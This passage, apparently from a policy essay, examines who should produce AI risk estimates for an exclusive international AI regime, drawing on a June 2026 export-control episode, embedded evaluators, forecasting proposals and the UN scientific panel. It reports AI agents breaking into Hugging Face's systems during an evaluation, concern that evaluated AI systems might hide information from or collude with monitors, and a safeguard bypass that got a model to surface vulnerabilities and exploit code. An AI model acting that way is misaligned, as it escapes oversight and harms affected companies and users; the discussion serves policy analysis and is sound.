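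In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann studied how the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq was an extreme and immediate danger, even though the evidence was weak. Kaufmann blamed, among other things, the administration's control over intelligence, presidents' authority in foreign policy, fear after the September 11 attacks, and the failure of the press, independent experts and the opposition to challenge the claims. Members of an exclusive regime would have some of the same advantages, since they would hold much of the evidence about their own most advanced systems.

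People now make the same accusation about AI. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how quickly AI systems could be used to build better ones. The plan included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes Axios's reporting. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He had already dismissed the fears in September, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

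Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case against Amodei, granting that his concern may be genuine. Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters and was preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf concludes that society cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself, which supports stronger regulation than the industry wants.

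Some parts of Amodei's plan fit his company's interests better than others. A compulsory wait would probably hurt the leading company most, because it would give rivals time to catch up. A rich company can afford audits more easily than a small one. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on China, which hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The export controls are the part of his plan that most resembles an exclusive regime and where suspicion about his motives is most reasonable. Amodei defends them with a worst-case argument of his own, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and uses the same argument against a pause.

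But a person's stake in a claim doesn't make it false. If Amodei would warn of danger whether or not there was any, his warning isn't evidence either way. The listener should then keep the estimate that the other evidence supports, and not lower it because someone with a stake agrees with it.

People who gain from racing also have a motive to play the danger down. Companies earn more by releasing models quickly, investors want growth, and governments want military and economic advantages. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reported that some AI executives who complained about President Trump's improvised restrictions had earlier backed his program of deregulation. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, pointed out that most businesses have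 fought limits on competition.

Statements against the speaker's interest carry more weight. Some insiders at AI companies told Axios that the companies should stop training new models, although this would probably hurt their employers. That is better evidence of sincere alarm than a chief executive's call for rules the company can accept. It does not prove that AI is dangerous, because worried people may be more likely to speak to a reporter.

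Questions about motive also apply to the sources that treaty advocates cite. Scher and colleagues cite warnings from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as evidence that concern is widespread. Without these three, the draft would still cite Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a large survey of AI researchers. MIRI has no AI products to protect, but as a nonprofit devoted to AI risk, it also depends on people taking the risk seriously.

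### Tests for a worst-case argument

An excluded state could reasonably ask the defenders of a regime to meet these tests before it accepts a worst-case argument:

- They defend each of the four steps separately. Evidence that AI is dangerous supports the first two steps and says little about whether their regime would work.
- They count catastrophes on both sides. An estimate of the risk without the regime should come with an estimate of the risk that the regime would create through abuse, war or collapse.
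- They compare the regime with the best milder plan. For the MIRI draft, that might be a five-year pause, and for an exclusive regime, an inclusive one with strict limits.
- They accept the limits themselves. The MIRI draft does well here, since it would stop American and Chinese companies from training more powerful models. An exclusive regime that lets its members continue would fail.
- The argument still works without the testimony of people who would profit from the regime.
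- They name the evidence that would end the restrictions, and give the restricted states a say in judging it.

The MIRI draft only partly meets the last test. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt when, among other things, alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. But the United States and China could each veto a higher limit on training, so either could keep the halt in force after every other member thought the danger had passed.

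## Who may produce the risk numbers

A Kenyan minister who asks for the evidence behind a ban on frontier AI will mostly be asking the states that gain from the ban. Buchanan and Keohane call the general difficulty the "problem of factual knowledge". To judge whether an institution beats its alternatives, an outsider needs to know how it works, what effects it has and what the alternatives would achieve. Its officials may withhold this information, make it very hard to obtain, or never put it into a form that outsiders can understand.

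The minister can't measure how much risk an exclusive regime removes, but can ask its members for their estimate and the evidence behind it, and notice whether they provide them. Buchanan and Keohane hold that if an institution persistently fails to give outsiders the information they need to judge it, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. They borrow an example from the economics of used cars, in which a buyer is justified in concluding that a car is probably poor if the seller won't let a competent mechanic examine it.

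This duty requires more than releasing documents. The information has to be affordable and intelligible, and it has to reach people who are able and willing to act on it, including critics who dispute whom the institution should answer to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. Officials must also justify their most controversial decisions publicly, early enough for critics to respond. Washington and Beijing would therefore not meet this duty just by showing each other their test results.

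A regime's refusal to share its evidence, like a used-car seller's refusal to allow an inspection, is a weaker sign of a problem when an honest party might refuse too. The members of a regime might hide their evidence because it is poor, or because it describes a way past an AI system's safeguards that would help attackers. Suppose the minister thinks the members' estimate is as likely to be unsound as sound, and expects every regime with an unsound estimate to refuse to publish its evidence, along with half of those with a sound one. A refusal then raises the chance that the estimate is unsound only from 50% to 67%. A refusal would be more informative if the minister asked instead to send an expert who would keep the technical details secret, because a regime with a sound estimate would have much less reason to refuse. If only one in ten of those regimes refused, and every regime with an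 unsound estimate still did, a refusal would raise the chance to 91%.

Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm. Negotiators with an audience may posture aggressively, which makes the talks more likely to collapse. They propose a strong presumption of transparency that good reasons can override. They lean toward openness because further public discussion can correct the effects of too much of it, while the public cannot respond to a decision it never hears about.

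### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

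That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which it complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Officials had described, only verbally, how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought the flaws it uncovered were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models.

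The government's reasons did not all become public at once. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, that Anthropic had declined to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given a different reason in the letter itself, which Reuters saw three days later. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters story that Dawn ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.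 A source close to Anthropic replied in the same article that officials had offered no details and had demanded that the company take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

These reasons call for different evidence and would stop applying at different times. Better safeguards would address the worry about a bypass, but the worry about the government's own systems would remain until the government strengthened them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, and that he restricted all foreign nationals under a rule about a short list of countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for applying that rule to all foreign nationals, though it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern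 some factual basis.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Every other model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The company added that researchers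 at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

A company in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 would have had very little to go on while the order was in force:

| Claim in support of the order | What the company could check |
|---|---|
| Somebody had got past Fable 5's safeguards | Only Anthropic's partial confirmation, since the model was off |
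| The bypass gave attackers something new | Other models' general abilities, but not their performance on the flaws Amazon had used |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Nothing beyond the models' publicly known abilities |
| Cutting off every foreigner was necessary | Nothing until Anthropic described the new classifier |

The classifier suggests that a milder remedy was available within three weeks. But officials say they asked for a voluntary pause before resorting to the order, and customers can't tell which side is right about those phone calls.

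Buchanan and Keohane expect outsiders such as campaign groups, journalists and independent experts to make up for some of what insiders hide, and say officials behave better when they don't know how much outsiders know. This worked fairly well in June. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Two days later four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it, the results for comparable models and the criteria for lifting it.

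An excluded state would want answers to those questions, but it would have no member of Congress to ask them. Foreign customers depended on people who could pressure American officials. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that one American customer with staff in Canada sued the government but dropped the case once access returned. Britain was slightly better placed than Kenya because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users still lost access.

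The episode is an imperfect model of an exclusive regime. The order restricted the use of AI but left foreigners free to develop their own, and eighteen days is too short for a refusal to explain to count as "persistent". But the government could have acted the same way for much longer. When Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

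Neither side was an impartial judge of the danger. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier that year after a dispute about military uses of its models. Neither Anthropic, in its two statements, nor Lutnick, in announcing the withdrawal, gave a probability that anything would go wrong.

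### Seeing the evidence and having no stake in it

The people with the best access to the evidence usually have the most to gain or lose from the risk estimate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, reports that companies design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data companies choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill without rigorous independent assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo.

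Member governments would have intelligence about foreign projects, which the companies lack. But secret intelligence is hard to use as a public justification. Showing it can reveal how spies obtained it, and officials who keep it secret can exaggerate it, as happened before the Iraq war. Governments also answer to their own voters, so an American president who overstated the danger from a Kenyan laboratory would lose very few votes.

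In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders work inside their laboratories. In October Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access much like that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

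This is an improvement over relying on what companies choose to release. An evaluator who sees unreleased models can warn the world earlier, and a narrow redaction does far less damage than a veto. Still, a redaction could remove the result an excluded state most needs, and a delay of a few months is long when models change so quickly. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish. A Kenyan official can read the reports but can't choose the evaluators or decide what they investigate.

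Evaluators can also answer only some of the minister's questions. They can find out whether a company's model deceives its testers, but not whether China would keep a treaty or whether a ban would push a project into secrecy. Forecasters can address the other questions and are independent of the companies, but they work mostly from public evidence, and nobody can confirm their accuracy about rare disasters. The two groups would do better together, with evaluators reporting what the systems can do and forecasters estimating what would happen under each regime.

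### What the UN panel says about uncertainty

An excluded state's best claim to a voice is in the UN's scientific panel. The General Assembly appointed the members, who serve in a personal capacity. Eight of the 40 come from African countries, though none from Kenya. The United States and China have two each. The secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

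The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The executive summary gives no probability for this, and "may" is as compatible with the skeptics' 0.12% as with the worried group's 20%.

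In September the panel published a brief about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty about one as evidence that people would stay in control. The announcement gives no probability either.

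That is a defensible way to describe an incident, since one breach is weak evidence of how often much worse ones happen. But it gives the minister no number to compare with a 5% threshold. The UN's climate panel shows that a large scientific body can be more precise. Its reports use a fixed scale in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

The AI panel may have trouble doing the same. Its members affirm a broad consensus without having to endorse every point, so the text doesn't show how much they disagree. They could publish their individual estimates instead of agreeing on wording. Their mandate to document scientific agreement and disagreement would cover a range of estimates, but they have to avoid prescribing policy, and estimating the risk under an exclusive and an inclusive regime would come close to recommending one of them. The mandate is also limited to non-military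 matters, which excludes the military intelligence concern behind the June order.

The panel depends on others for access. It writes that most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that most depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit. The panel can point out this dependence, but its job is to assess existing evidence, and it has no inspectors. Speed is less of a problem. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, but the September brief shows that the panel can respond to an event within months.

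### Forecasts from inside the laboratories

Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) proposes using AI forecasting systems to get around the conflict between secrecy and openness. An outside body or a government agency would run the systems, which would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory. They would work in a sealed environment, and only probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators would leave it.

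Each system would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the laboratory carried on with its plans. The regulator would watch these estimates on a dashboard. If one rose above a set level, the laboratory would have to pause. It could resume after the estimated risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck wants this partly because many existing plans take effect only when someone has demonstrated a dangerous ability, which may be too late.

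The questions would be as exact as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, forecasters estimate how likely it is that, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029. The incident counts only if access to the model contributed substantially. The entry specifies the condition, the harm, the deadline, the place and the model's causal role, so forecasters who disagree are still judging the same event.

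Risk numbers appeal to excluded states because the regime can share them without sharing any code. If the regime published the dashboard, Nairobi would see the estimated danger rise at the same time as Washington. But regulators would keep the explanations private, so Nairobi would not know whether a rise from 2% to 6% reflected a real discovery or a bad forecasting system.

Abaluck accepts that the systems are not ready. As of June 2026, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, and he would require them to do well first on more frequent events, such as the dates of model releases. Good results would show skill at forecasting laboratories' near-term progress. They would be much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting million-death disasters, for the same reason that no track record settles which human forecaster to believe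 about 2100.

He also worries that companies or the AI systems under evaluation might hide information from the evaluators, or that the systems might collude with them. His remedies include heavy penalties for companies, and several evaluators of different origins whose identities the laboratories don't know. Excluded states could make use of having several evaluators, because nothing in the design would prevent them from choosing one.

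The dashboard would show only how dangerous the current plans are, but Abaluck concedes that decisions depend on how the danger changes under different rules. He thinks estimates of that change would vary too much with the details of each rule. This is a reason to spell out the details, as the biology forecasters did with their two precautions.

The producers compare roughly as follows:

| Producer | Access | Independence | Skill | Openness | Answers to excluded states |
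|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member governments | Secret intelligence and what companies share | Low | Uneven | Low | No |
| AI companies | Full, for their own systems | Low | High | As much as they choose | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Good, within an agreed scope | Moderate | High on AI, not on treaties | Reports with redactions | No |
| Forecasters | Mostly public evidence | Fairly high | Unproven on rare disasters | High | No |
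| UN panel | Mostly public evidence | Fairly high | High on science | High | Partly, through the General Assembly |
| Abaluck's systems | Very good | Depends on who runs them | Below the best humans | Numbers, with sealed reasons | Not as proposed |

No producer does well in every column, and they do worst in the last, which covers whether they answer to Kenya. More skill would not help, because accountability depends on who appoints a producer and who can question it.

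### Deciding how much proof is enough

Even an honest expert would have to decide how much evidence justifies calling AI dangerous. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions depend on values. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Douglas discusses studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Experts who examined the same liver slides disagreed about how many showed tumors. The slides alone don't determine whether it is worse to count the doubtful cases as cancer, which makes needless regulation more likely, or to leave them out, which makes it more likely that people will be poisoned.

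Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. After the June order it tightened them again, accepting that they would interrupt routine coding more often. The false alarms inconvenience programmers, while the misses would harm victims of cyberattacks.

The dispute over the order was also partly about the standard of proof. Both sides agreed that somebody had found a way around a safeguard. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no frontier company could release anything new, because perfect safeguards don't seem possible. Officials evidently thought a lower standard was appropriate for a model with those hacking abilities.

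A standard of proof also depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. In the running example, compared with the inclusive regime, the exclusive one imposes an extra burden of 15 units and prevents expected losses of 300p, so it is better when p exceeds 5%. Suppose the excluded states bear all 15 units, while members and excluded states would each suffer half of the losses from a catastrophe. Each side then gains 150p from the exclusive regime. The members bear no extra burden, so they should prefer it at any risk above zero, while the excluded states should prefer it only if the risk is above 10%. If the members alone set the standard, they can adopt a very low one without misreporting any evidence.

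The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that experts should state probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. This is good advice, and it is the reason to state a verdict as "legitimate if the risk exceeds X". The probabilities still depend on some value judgments, because somebody has to decide which experts to ask, how to pool their answers and what counts as a catastrophe. The choice of pooling rule alone could change the verdict when the skeptics' and the worried group's forecasts are combined.

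In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the most influential approach to studying existential risk relies on ambiguous definitions and a moral outlook that most people don't share, and that its assumptions could be used to justify dangerous measures. They want a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. Their argument is about a research community, but it also applies to a treaty, where people who will live with a risk ought to help define it.

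The usual definition of catastrophe shows why. Kenya has about 55 million people, less than 1% of humanity, so a disaster that killed every Kenyan and nobody else would not count as a catastrophe in most of the forecasts. The definition suits research on threats to civilization as a whole, but in a comparison of regimes such a disaster would get no weight unless somebody added it, and a Kenyan delegate would be much more likely to think of that.

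Being at risk gives people a claim to help decide what counts as harm and how much proof a restriction needs, but it doesn't make them better judges of whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. The argument from exposure therefore supports giving excluded states a share in setting the definitions and the standard of proof. It supports having them produce the technical estimate only to the extent that they have the skill.

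Excluded states have a separate claim to an explanation because the regime would restrict them. Buchanan and Keohane include respect for people as beings guided by reasons among democratic values. An institution that publicly justifies its rules appeals to more than the fear of punishment. If the members tell Kenya to close a laboratory because the risk is 12%, they owe Kenya an explanation of that figure. They would owe it even if the figure were exactly right, just as a judge who convicts the right person still has to give reasons.

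A very strict version of this duty would forbid members from relying on secret evidence at all, so they would have to ignore true warnings from their intelligence services. British courts compromise in some national security cases by having a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, examine secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. Kenya's expert could examine a regime's evidence on similar terms. But British advocates face tight limits on talking to the people they represent once they have seen the material, and Kenya's expert would need to be able to report at least whether the evidence supported the estimate.

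### What wide participation can cost

The strongest reason to leave the numbers to a few experts is accuracy, because a delegate with a national interest can easily distort a pooled estimate. Suppose ten reviewers each put the risk at 4%. If one of them says 60% instead, perhaps because that reviewer's government wants the ban, the average rises to 9.6% and passes the 5% threshold. The median would stay at 4%, but a larger bloc could move it. An excluded state could manipulate the figure in the other direction. These are good reasons to publish each estimate separately under its author's name and to be wary of combining them.

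Skill is also scarce outside the leading states. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. An excluded state such as Kenya could appoint a foreign university or a nonprofit like METR instead of its own citizens, and would gain most of the protection as long as it chose the appointee and could dismiss it.

Participation takes time, too. If officials believe that a model will help attackers within hours, they can't wait for 40 experts to meet. But urgency can excuse only a first step taken without them. The US government could have cut off access on 12 June and shown its evidence to reviewers a week later. A regime could let its members act at once but have the restriction expire after, say, 30 days unless they have shown reviewers their reasons. When a treaty takes years to negotiate, urgency is no reason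 to keep excluded states away from the estimates.

However, a right to see the evidence must not become a right to delay action until the evidence is complete. An excluded state that wants to keep building can always ask for one more study, and the evidence dilemma means that conclusive proof might come only with a disaster. This limit is consistent with Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy, which requires that critics be able to obtain information and contest an institution's goals but does not, at present, require everyone affected to take part in evaluating it.

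The most difficult objection is security, because every additional reviewer might leak a model's weaknesses or a company's methods, or be recruited by a spy service. Abaluck's sealed environment would reduce this danger, as would having reviewers run tests only on the company's premises, but neither would remove it completely. The members would have to decide whether an estimate that other states have reason to believe is worth a somewhat higher chance of a leak, given that states that don't believe the estimate are more likely to build in secret.

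### What a fair process would need

A fair process would begin with published assumptions. Abaluck's template for a forecast can be adapted to a regime. Each entry would say exactly what event the number is about:

| Item | Example for an exclusive regime |
|---|---|
| Condition | The treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028, members keep training frontier models under inspection, and excluded states may not |
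| Harm | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Also counted | Any single country loses more than a tenth of its people |
| Deadline | 31 December 2050 |
| Causes included | Loss of control, misuse, and war over enforcing the treaty |
| AI at the start | The same abilities in 2028 as in the forecasts for the other options |

The same forecasters would fill in one version for an inclusive regime and another for no agreement, changing only the condition. They would then have to state openly what they expect of the members' own laboratories and how far they expect the excluded states to comply, and critics could challenge each expectation separately.

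The process would also need rival risk estimates. The members, the excluded states and an independent panel would each publish an estimate with reasons and answer the others' main objections in writing. The parties should combine the estimates only by a rule agreed beforehand. If the members estimate a risk above their threshold and the excluded states estimate one below it, ministers will at least know which assumption divides the two sides.

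Reviewers whom the excluded states choose should be able to question a company's evaluators, commission tests on unreleased models and read the secret intelligence that the members rely on. A company could ask them not to publish details that would help an attacker, but someone outside the company should decide whether to grant the request. At a minimum, the reviewers should be free to publish whether the evidence they saw supports the members' figure and whether anyone refused to show them something.

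Every estimate should have an expiry date, probably no more than a year away, given how quickly the biology experts' forecast went out of date. A major incident or a new generation of models should prompt an earlier revision. Old estimates should remain public so that readers can see whether members raise theirs whenever the ban comes up for renewal. If a member keeps the reviewers out, the other parties should disregard its estimate and decide using the rest.
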